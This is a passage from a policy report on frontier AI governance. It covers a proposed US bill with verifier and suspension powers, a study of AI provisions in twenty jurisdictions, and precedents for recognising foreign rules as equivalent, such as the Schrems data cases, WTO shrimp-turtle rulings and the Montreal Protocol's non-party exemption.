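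The strictest tier would cover developers with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or up to 90 days, renewable, on a full one. A developer that ignored the order could face penalties of $10 million a day. No national law in the table gives a government an emergency power so specific to frontier models. Because the power extends to internal use, it would cover the kind of incident that occurred in testing in July.

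The verifier's standard may satisfy Americans more than foreigners. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A very useful model could therefore be allowed to carry more risk than a less useful one. A country that shared the risk but received few of the benefits might reasonably want a stricter limit.

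The main dispute about the bill concerns preemption, the federal override of state laws. As introduced, the bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected in the Washington Examiner that the earlier draft replaced a state floor with a federal ceiling.

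Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

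The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This has probably improved the bill's chances, but the majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The president wants a lighter national standard, and in March his administration urged Congress to preempt state laws it considered too burdensome, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported.

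So far the administration has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. The three state laws still stand legally because none of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) confirmed at the end of November.

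Pressure can weaken a state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. A foreign government that relied on American state laws would have to allow for such changes. It would also have to allow for state laws surviving federal opposition, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them.

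### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The countries in the table are unusually active. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, plus the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions with the means to detect breaches, and serious incident reporting. They used a language model to help find and classify provisions, checked its proposals by hand, and had outside experts review the findings for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

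The paper found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, which contained 382 provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, or fifteen by the count in the paper's conclusion. Only 85 provisions (22 per cent) were in binding law, and more than half of those were from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Britain had 44 provisions, more than any other country in the sample except Australia. Twelve were binding, all in laws on online safety and crime, but none of these imposed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests frontier models that companies choose to submit.

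Provisions on evaluation were common, but only six of the 136 were binding. Self-assessment was the usual method. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. In one passage, however, they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. The discrepancy may arise because the duty is weak, since the article only tells operators of high-impact AI to make efforts to obtain certification.

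Incident reporting duties were even rarer. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, and only three provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of these were European, and the third applied to AI in Brazilian courts.

The study's limits affect how well these numbers can support an argument about treaties. It excludes all military and national-security rules, as well as the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models. It records what texts require but does not measure compliance. The researchers acknowledge that the EU was bound to score well because they based their categories partly on EU law.

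Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Most countries had reasonable institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

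### Gaps a state can close, and developers it can't reach

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Often a country already has the necessary rules and institutions but hasn't connected them. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. A parliament could give its own institute that power without other countries' approval. It could also add a deadline and a penalty to an existing reporting duty. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, closed a gap of this kind in 2026 when it created a certification scheme to support restrictions dating from 2023.

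Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, doubts that countries without a frontier developer can use such laws to constrain one. As Schwab and colleagues present his case, the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. In his view, countries could once regulate foreign technology companies because few politicians elsewhere paid attention, but this is no longer the case. He concludes that these countries should focus on how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

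His point about delay needs qualifying. The EU's amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to late 2027 and 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year. The point about political fragility is harder to answer, because the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August.

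Leicht disagrees with Schwab and colleagues less than it seems. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 ban a use of AI and 24 ban a capability. Schwab and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have already made the shift to regulating use that Leicht recommends. The fixes they propose would make national supervision more effective, but they don't show that a stronger British institute could compel a Californian company to hand over an unreleased model. Barring the model from the British market would do little if the company ran it only on its own servers.

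The United States can regulate its frontier AI developers directly, before and during training, which gives it more scope for national rules than any other country in the sample. Its federal government has the least need of a treaty to control development at home, but it has so far chosen not to legislate.

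## How governments judge foreign rules to be equivalent

A state that relies on its own rules instead of a treaty needs other governments to accept those rules as a substitute. The usual legal term for this is equivalence, a finding that another state's rules achieve what one's own rules or a treaty require, even though they differ. Governments have made such findings for decades about fishing nets, meat, financial contracts and personal data. Some approvals have lasted for years, while others have been struck down in court or have lapsed because of an unrelated dispute.

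### Three tests

Officials can compare foreign rules with their own in three ways. One is a same-text test, in which they check whether the foreign law contains the same requirements. This test is the easiest to apply, since a lawyer can compare the two texts directly. But it leaves the foreign parliament nothing to decide, and a country can pass the test by copying a law it never enforces.

A same-result test lets the other country choose its own methods as long as they achieve the same level of protection. Someone then has to define the result and find a way to measure it. This is feasible for turtle deaths in fishing nets but much harder for how well a country protects privacy, where assessors may go back to comparing the texts of the two countries' rules.

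An enforcement test requires the same result and proof of it in practice, such as inspections, penalties and complaints that led to action. The applicant has to let its regulators' work be examined as well as its laws. This makes the test the most demanding of the three, and its findings the quickest to go out of date. A new government can cut an inspectorate's funding or dismiss its head, so rules that passed the test last year may fail it now even if they have not changed.

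### Sea turtles and the choice of method

The difference between requiring other countries to adopt the same rules and requiring them to achieve the same result decided a long dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A 1989 US law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless the American government certified the exporting country. American trawlers had to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, grids that let turtles escape. The law required foreign programmes only to be "comparable" to the American one, but under 1996 guidelines officials in practice demanded essentially the same programme, including the devices. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

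In October 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted that the United States could restrict shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, but objected to how officials had applied the law. They had not considered whether a different programme might suit conditions in other countries, and they had refused even shrimp caught with an approved device if the boat fished in the waters of an uncertified country. Countries applying for certification had no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. The Appellate Body found that this treatment was arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination.

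The United States kept the law and rewrote the guidelines in 1999. A country could now win certification with a programme "comparable in effectiveness", whatever methods it used. Malaysia also challenged the new guidelines and lost in 2001, because the Appellate Body thought this standard gave exporters enough flexibility. The United States also had to negotiate seriously and in good faith for an international agreement on turtles, but it could apply the law before one existed.

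A government can therefore make market access depend on a result it has chosen alone, as long as it leaves the method open and treats applicants fairly. The ruling concerned trade in goods, so it applies less clearly to online services. It also partly supports both sides of the argument about treaties, because a state outside a treaty may use its own methods, but other states may still set the standard those methods have to meet.

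### Who has to be convinced

Two WTO agreements contain general clauses on equivalence, and small differences in their wording matter a lot. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Article 4 legally requires an importing country to accept a foreign measure as equivalent to its own, even when the two differ, if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that the measure achieves the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporter bears the burden of proof and must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing.

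The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers most other product rules, from toys to electrical plugs. Its Article 2.7 obliges members only to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations, provided "they are satisfied" that these adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. The importing government must consider the request honestly, but it decides the answer. An exporter would much prefer the SPS wording, because a panel can test a demonstration against evidence more easily than it can test whether a government is satisfied.

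Article 4 works only if the importing country can state what level of protection it wants, which is manageable for bacteria in chicken. If a government has never decided how much risk it will accept, the exporting country has no definite standard to meet. In 2001, the committee that oversees the SPS Agreement tried to reduce this problem by asking importing countries to explain the purpose of a measure and the risk it addresses, and to respond to equivalence requests, normally within six months.

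### The procedure from application to withdrawal

Equivalence procedures differ in detail but follow similar steps. Two of the best developed are the EU's procedure for personal data and the American one for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate. The EU calls a positive finding an adequacy decision. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator for most derivatives, calls its version substituted compliance, because a foreign dealer follows its home rule instead of the American one.

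1. Someone applies. A dealer or its home regulator can ask the CFTC for a finding, and an exporting government makes the request in food trade. For personal data, the European Commission chooses which countries to assess, and a government that wants a decision cannot force it to begin.
2. The applicant supplies evidence. The CFTC expects the foreign rules themselves, an explanation of how they meet the aims of the American ones, and an account of how the home regulator supervises and enforces them. The European Commission examines a country's privacy law, its regulators and its courts, and also what police and intelligence services may do with the data.
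3. The importing side decides. The CFTC's commissioners make the American finding. In the EU, the Commission drafts the decision, obtains a non-binding opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and needs the approval of a committee of member states. The country under assessment can lobby but has no vote.
4. The decision may carry conditions. In 2019 the EU approved Japan after the Japanese regulator had adopted extra rules for data arriving from Europe. Britain's approval of 2021 had an expiry date four years later. The CFTC goes rule by rule and can accept a foreign requirement on record-keeping while insisting on its own for reporting.
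5. The approving government reviews its finding and can withdraw it. EU law requires a review of each adequacy decision at least every four years, and the Commission can amend, suspend or repeal a decision if protection declines.

The first review of the current EU-US data arrangement illustrates what such a check involves. The Commission took evidence from civil-society groups, trade associations, American agencies, European regulators and the public, and officials from both sides met in July 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. The review found that the United States had set up the promised institutions, but it was too early to establish much about how well they worked.

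A country can also lose its status without changing anything at home. In 2019 the Commission withdrew recognition of Argentina's, Australia's, Brazil's, Canada's and Singapore's rules on credit-rating agencies, because the EU had tightened its own rules and these countries had not followed. A state that gained recognition for its AI law would face the same pressure to keep up.

### Essentially equivalent: the Schrems judgments

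The hardest tests of equivalence so far have concerned personal data sent from Europe to the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. EU law lets companies transfer data freely only to countries with an adequate level of protection. In 2000 the European Commission found that protection was adequate for data sent to US companies that had joined Safe Harbour, a set of privacy principles published by the US Department of Commerce. Companies joined by certifying their own compliance in a letter to the department. By September 2013 more than 3,200 had joined.

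Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish privacy regulator in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The regulator replied that the Commission had already settled the question. Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid.

The judgment, known as Schrems I, set the standard that European courts have applied since. A foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical to it. Its methods may differ if they prove effective in practice. The judges thus rejected the same-text test and combined the other two. They also told the Commission to examine a country's practice as well as its rules, to check its findings periodically, and to expect strict review in court.

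Safe Harbour failed because of the American law around it more than the wording of its principles. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015) that the Commission had examined only the scheme and had never found that American law as a whole gave equivalent protection. The principles bound companies but not public authorities, and companies had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security. Europeans had no legal means to see or correct the data American agencies held about them.

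The judges did not object to self-certification itself, but said its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish breaches. Many voluntary schemes would fail this requirement, including the White House Accord on AI, which has no penalties.

The replacement, the Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to 2020. American officials gave written assurances about surveillance, and the State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle European complaints. In Schrems II, the Court of Justice held that American surveillance law still went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. The ombudsperson did not make up for this because the office could not make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies.

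Data kept flowing because the same judgment left another legal route open. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020) confirmed that companies could still use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. But without the equivalence decision, thousands of companies using these clauses had to assess for themselves whether foreign law would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise, work the Commission had previously done for them.

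### A framework resting on an executive order

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. President Joe Biden prepared for it in October 2022 by signing Executive Order 14086, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. His attorney general issued a regulation creating the Data Protection Review Court, which sits within the Justice Department and hears complaints from Europeans. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes these measures as the basis for the Commission's decision. Congress passed no law, and a later president can revoke the executive order without congressional approval.

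Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the American texts sufficiently safeguarded the review court's independence, even though those texts were not a statute. It also accepted that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body, as long as judges could review the collection afterwards. Latombe appealed to the higher Court of Justice. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists both points among his grounds. He also objects that the American president may secretly update the purposes of bulk collection.

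A ruling on equivalence depends heavily on the date at which the court examines the facts. The General Court confirmed that American data protection had been adequate when the Commission adopted its decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Protection des données*, 2025). By the time of the judgment, Donald Trump had removed Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agency that reviews how the complaints system works. The Record reported that the board was left with one Republican member and could neither open nor close projects. An American district court ruled the removals unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. Lawyers were still arguing the case in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

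The General Court judged the decision on the facts as of July 2023, so none of this could count against it. EU Law Analysis (2025) criticised the choice of date as a departure from earlier case law, and in Schrems I the Court of Justice did say that judges must take account of later events. The difference may be procedural, because Latombe challenged the decision directly, and in such cases EU courts normally look at the facts on the day of adoption, whereas Schrems's case was referred by an Irish court. But a court that considers only those facts can hardly test enforcement, since a new system has no enforcement record on the day it is adopted.

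The review court still has little track record. It had received only two complaints by May 2026, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026). Scott also wrote that the president can remove its judges. Under the regulation, only the attorney general can dismiss them, and only for cause, but the executive branch created that protection itself. In *EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, objected to the Latombe ruling mainly because an executive order, not a law, guarantees the judges' independence. As of May 2026, Trump had not withdrawn or narrowed the order.

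A US Supreme Court ruling has since weakened another basis for the framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces participating companies' privacy promises, and the adequacy decision cites the rule that a president could remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that rule unconstitutional in Trump v. Slaughter. A month later, EDPB chair Anu Talus wrote to the European Commission to ask whether its decision still worked as intended. Talus (2026) argued in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that an independent supervisor is a key element of adequacy.

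Officials on both sides deny that the ruling does any damage. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that an American official told a conference in November that the FTC can still fully enforce companies' commitments. Duball also reports that a Commission official said an assessment was under way but she expected no consequences, since the judgment mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, likewise reject the claim that the FTC's loss of independence undoes the complaints system. Their view is reasonable because Slaughter concerned a limit that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the limits protecting the review court are ones the executive branch placed on itself. But the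 executive can remove its own limits, so this argument is a better reply to the legal objection than to the practical one.

More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, and the framework remained valid while Latombe's appeal was pending. Schrems was preparing a further challenge based on Slaughter. The United States has changed its rules twice to satisfy European judges, but it has still not put the main safeguards for Europeans into a statute that would bind the next president.

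### Derivatives dealers and Swiss shares

Substituted compliance for derivatives has attracted far less litigation, partly because the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives up less control. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended US rules to some derivatives business abroad, so foreign dealers faced two sets of requirements for the same trades. In December 2013 the CFTC found many rules in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland comparable to its own. For all six, it accepted local rules on how a firm runs itself, such as risk management, in place of its own. It also accepted some rules on individual trades, but only from the EU and Japan.

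Under a 2020 rule, the CFTC considers the scope and aims of the foreign standards, whether they achieve comparable outcomes, and whether the home regulator can supervise and enforce them. It can attach conditions to a finding of comparability, and can change or revoke the finding. If a dealer breaks the home rule it relies on, the CFTC can take action for a breach of the matching American rule, so American officials don't have to trust the foreign regulator completely. They have this power only because the dealers have registered with them and want American customers.

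The EU's treatment of Swiss stock exchanges shows that a good legal system may not be enough to secure lasting recognition. EU investment firms had to trade many shares on European exchanges or on foreign ones that the Commission had recognised. The published criteria for recognition include authorisation, effective supervision and enforcement, clear listing rules, disclosure by companies and protection against market abuse. In December 2017 the Commission found that the Swiss exchanges met these criteria, but it approved them for only one year. It had just approved exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia without a time limit. The Commission tied any extension for Switzerland to progress on a broader treaty about the country's relations with the EU.

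The EU extended recognition once, for six months. It let recognition lapse at the end of June 2019 after negotiations on the treaty stalled, although no one claimed that Swiss supervision had got worse.

From 1 July, Switzerland used a countermeasure it had prepared and barred exchanges in the EU from trading Swiss companies' shares. The European requirement did not cover shares that hardly traded in the EU, so European firms could go on buying most Swiss shares in Zurich. The Zurich exchange kept its business because it was the main market for shares that European investors wanted, and a country that offers nothing so hard to replace could not have responded in the same way.

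### How much the law restrains the politics

Critics of equivalence say it is a political decision presented as a legal one, and the Swiss case supports them. The Commission had found that Switzerland met the published criteria, but recognition still ended for a reason unrelated to them. Discretion can also work in a country's favour. In 2013 the Commission concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue as it was, but left it in place, citing the harm that revoking it would do to companies. It has since approved two further American arrangements. A small country with the same surveillance laws would probably not have been given three attempts.

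Courts have overruled governments when a great deal of money was at stake. The Court of Justice struck down two data arrangements that the Commission and much of European and American business wanted to keep. The WTO's Appellate Body made the United States replace a rigid demand with a flexible one and give applicants a fair procedure. In 2010 a WTO panel ruled against an American law that had stopped food-safety officials from spending money on approving Chinese poultry, because Congress had imposed the ban without a scientific risk assessment to support it. Applicants can also learn from published criteria what they need to change. Biden's 2022 executive order, for example, addresses the Court's objections in Schrems II almost point by point.

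These cases limit the power to approve foreign rules much more than the power to refuse them. Anyone whose data crosses the Atlantic can challenge an adequacy decision as too generous, starting with a complaint to a national regulator. A government that the Commission refuses to assess has no comparable route, because EU law allows the Commission to recognise a country but does not require it to. Swiss exchanges that met every published criterion had no obvious claim to a longer approval. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement is the exception, since it gives a country that demonstrates equivalence a right to acceptance. That right is now harder to enforce because the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can often stall the case by filing an appeal that cannot be heard.

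Courts are slow as well. Safe Harbour operated for fifteen years before judges found that the Commission had never made the required finding, and the Privacy Shield operated for four years before judges struck it down. Companies could still transfer data by switching to contractual clauses. Delay would matter more if the approved rules were meant to prevent an irreversible accident, because a later judgment could not undo the harm.

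The objection is therefore too strong for equivalence in general but fairly accurate for applicants with little leverage. How well such a state is protected depends on which guarantees it obtains before it applies: a duty on the deciding government to accept rules that meet the standard, written reasons within a deadline, an appeal to someone other than that government, and a ban on withdrawing recognition for unrelated reasons. In Switzerland's case the criteria were published, but it had none of these guarantees.

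## Treaties that give compliant non-members the benefits of membership

Members of a treaty can agree in advance to treat a non-member as a member if it follows the treaty's rules. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a clause, and twenty-three countries and territories tried to use it in 1993.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Protocol limits how much each party may produce and consume of listed chemicals. The original list covered the main CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A limit on members alone would have been easy to undercut, because factories outside the treaty could have supplied the market. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) therefore cuts off trade with non-parties in stages:

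- Parties had to stop importing the original chemicals from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993.
- They also had to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals. The list of these products took effect on 27 May 1992, according to UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), and parties had a year to act on it.
- They had to discourage exports of the relevant technology and give no new subsidies or credit for such exports.

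The Protocol's accounting rules add to the pressure. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 a party can't subtract what it exports to non-parties. A party that makes 100 tonnes of a chemical and exports 20 of them to a non-party is therefore counted as consuming 100 tonnes, not 80.

The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records that they dropped the idea as unfeasible because their technical advisers could not identify most of these goods.

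Article 4(8) of the Montreal Protocol lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it is "in full compliance" with the limits on chemicals and with Article 4, and if it has submitted the same kind of data that parties submit. Because Article 4 bans trade with non-parties, a non-party seeking the exemption must enforce the ban against other non-parties. The test is whether it achieves the same results as parties do, and tonnes of a chemical are easy to compare.

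However, the exemption gives a non-member less than membership would. It allows parties to trade with the non-member but doesn't oblige them to, and it leaves the restrictions on technology and subsidies in place. The non-member also has no vote at the meeting where the parties decide whether it complies.

A country can be a party for some chemicals and a non-party for others. When the parties add chemicals by amendment, Article 4(9) treats any country that has not accepted the new controls as a non-party for those chemicals. Belgium, a party to the original Protocol, was among the applicants in 1993 because it had not yet ratified the London Amendment of 1990, which added more CFCs and two solvents.

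### Who applied in 1993, and what they got

The parties adopted their procedure for applicants in Copenhagen on 25 November 1992 (ECOLEX, *Decision IV/17C*, 1992), a few weeks before the export ban was due to begin. A non-party that by 31 March 1993 notified the Protocol's secretariat that it was in full compliance and sent supporting data would be provisionally exempt until the next annual meeting. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* limited this relief to the bans on exports to non-parties, so applicants could keep buying the chemicals from parties but could not sell to them. For countries that had joined the Protocol but not its London Amendment, the export ban on the chemicals added by the amendment would start on 10 August 1993, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/17A*.

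Twelve non-parties and eleven parties that had not joined the London Amendment sent data, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (1993). The Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties, handles compliance. It reviewed the data in August, and the full meeting decided in November.

| Applicants | Applied | Data satisfied the committee | Exemption extended in November |
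|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the Protocol | 12 | 4 (Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Vietnam) | None |
| Outside only the London Amendment | 11 | 9, including Belgium, Hong Kong, Poland and Turkey | 4 (Jordan, Malta, Poland, Turkey) |

The review was brief. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993) shows that seven of the ten members met for one day in Geneva, dealt with the applications as one item among several, and finished at 4.15 p.m. They told nine applicants, including the Dominican Republic, Madagascar and Malta, to supply more information. The committee made no finding on the Philippines, which was on the list of applicants.

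The committee looked for missing figures, but Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that up to the end of 1995 it had never tried to check the accuracy of any country's data, although its mandate allowed this. Members' data went unchecked too, so non-members were not held to a lower standard, but their exemption depended on trusting what their governments reported. A treaty on frontier AI could hardly work this way if its members feared secret training runs.

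At their meeting in Bangkok in November 1993, the parties asked the secretariat to tell the applicants that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties. UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the exemption only for Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, which had asked for more time while they completed ratification of the London Amendment. All four had reported full compliance for 1992 and had to send data for 1993 by March 1994. Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar and Vietnam had also satisfied the committee but got no extension.

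The decision gives no reason for this difference. The four countries outside the Protocol may not have asked for an extension, and some of the applicants outside the London Amendment may have since ratified it and no longer needed one. The parties used the exemption mainly as a temporary measure for countries already moving toward ratification. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision VI/4*, they accepted that Poland and Turkey had complied in 1993, asked for another year's data, and welcomed both countries' intention to ratify in 1995. Asking for new data every year was sensible, because in 1995 Poland was one of five countries that told the committee they expected trouble meeting the limits.

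Members could also get financial help. In Bangkok the parties budgeted $510 million for 1994 to 1996 for a fund that helps developing countries in the treaty replace the chemicals. An exempt non-member could buy CFCs for a while longer but got no help replacing them. When the committee reviewed Lithuania's case again in 1995, after Lithuania had joined the Protocol, it pointed out that the country would get no international finance for ozone projects until it also ratified the London Amendment.

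Victor thinks the threat of trade restrictions helps explain why so many countries joined. By 2009 every state had ratified the Protocol, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. After that, the exemption no longer covered anyone. It may still have made the ban easier to defend under trade law, because parties could say they were penalising countries for breaking the limits, not for declining to sign. The United States had to show similar flexibility before the WTO accepted its turtle rules.

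### The American HFC law and the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to amend the Protocol and cut HFCs too. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019 without the United States.

Congress then did by statute what the treaty would have required. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act), which Donald Trump signed in December 2020 as part of a spending bill, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce HFC production and consumption in steps. The limits, set as percentages of a baseline drawn from past use, match the treaty's schedule for developed countries: 90 per cent through 2023, 60 per cent from 2024, 30 per cent from 2029, 20 per cent from 2034 and 15 per cent from 2036.

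Even the baselines match, although the two texts describe them differently. For consumption, the treaty takes a country's average HFC use in 2011 to 2013 and adds 15 per cent of its baseline for HCFCs, an older group of chemicals. That older baseline consists of HCFC use in 1989 plus 2.8 per cent of CFC use in the same year. The AIM Act adds 15 per cent of 1989 HCFC use and 0.42 per cent of 1989 CFC use, and

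0.15 x 2.8 per cent = 0.42 per cent.

Congress had therefore written the treaty's full formula into the AIM Act. The main difference was that the treaty's first limit applied from 2019 and the Act's from 2020, though the EPA only began issuing allowances to companies for 2022.

The Senate nevertheless approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, and the United States ratified it the next month. Trade was an important reason. The amendment bans trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033. If the United States had not ratified, Article 4(9) would have made it a non-party for HFCs, even though it was a founding party to the Protocol, and American producers would have lost most of their foreign HFC customers. The US Chamber of Commerce and chemical companies such as Honeywell and Chemours supported ratification, partly to protect their access to foreign markets.

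The United States could instead have asked for an exemption under Article 4(8), and its reduction schedule would have been a strong argument. But the other parties would have had to grant the exemption and might have wanted to renew it every year, as they did with Poland and Turkey. The applicant must also apply the trade ban itself, and the AIM Act does this only in part. From 2033 it bars HFC exports to countries that the EPA finds have no similar requirements or commitments, but it contains no matching ban on imports. American companies would have had to plan factories around a vote by foreign governments, whereas ratification gave them secure access and required little beyond existing law.

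The AIM Act, a national law, made it easy for the United States to join the treaty. It also let the country stay out for almost two years while making the same cuts, and an HFC reduction had the same effect on the atmosphere under the Act as under the treaty. Ratification gave other countries a legal claim if Congress ever repealed the law.

The exemption could be used again in 2033. When the WTO wrote its overview, 50 parties had not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment, though the number will have fallen since. At least one member, New Zealand, has prepared for non-members that comply. Its ozone rules recognise a "complying country" as well as a party, and the *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (New Zealand Legislation, 2018) extended that category to cover the HFC limits.

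### Waste, missiles and taxes

Three other arrangements give outsiders some benefits of membership. The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international trade in hazardous waste. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, is a political commitment by 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles, large drones and their parts. The global minimum tax, agreed in outline in 2021, is meant to make large multinationals pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in every country where they operate. In January 2026 nearly 150 countries agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempts multinationals with American parent companies from parts of the tax. They negotiated it through the Inclusive Framework, a body hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

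| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | What the outsider gains | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 4(8) | A meeting of the parties | The outsider's own data | Trade in the controlled chemicals | Yes; in the 1990s it lapsed unless renewed |
| Basel Convention, Article 11 | Each member that makes an agreement with the outsider | The terms of the agreement | Waste trade with that member | Yes, under the terms of the agreement |
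| MTCR adherence | The outsider declares it; each member decides what it is worth | A written declaration and the outsider's export record | Briefings and some credit with licensing officials | Yes; members owe it nothing |
| Side-by-side tax arrangement | The Inclusive Framework, by consensus | The outsider's tax law, judged against published criteria | Relief from two of three top-up taxes | In principle, after a review due by 2029 |

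The Basel Convention forbids members to trade hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement under Article 11, whose terms must be "not less environmentally sound" than the Convention's. Members must notify the Convention's secretariat of these agreements but don't need anyone's approval, so a member and a non-member can decide for themselves that their terms meet this standard.

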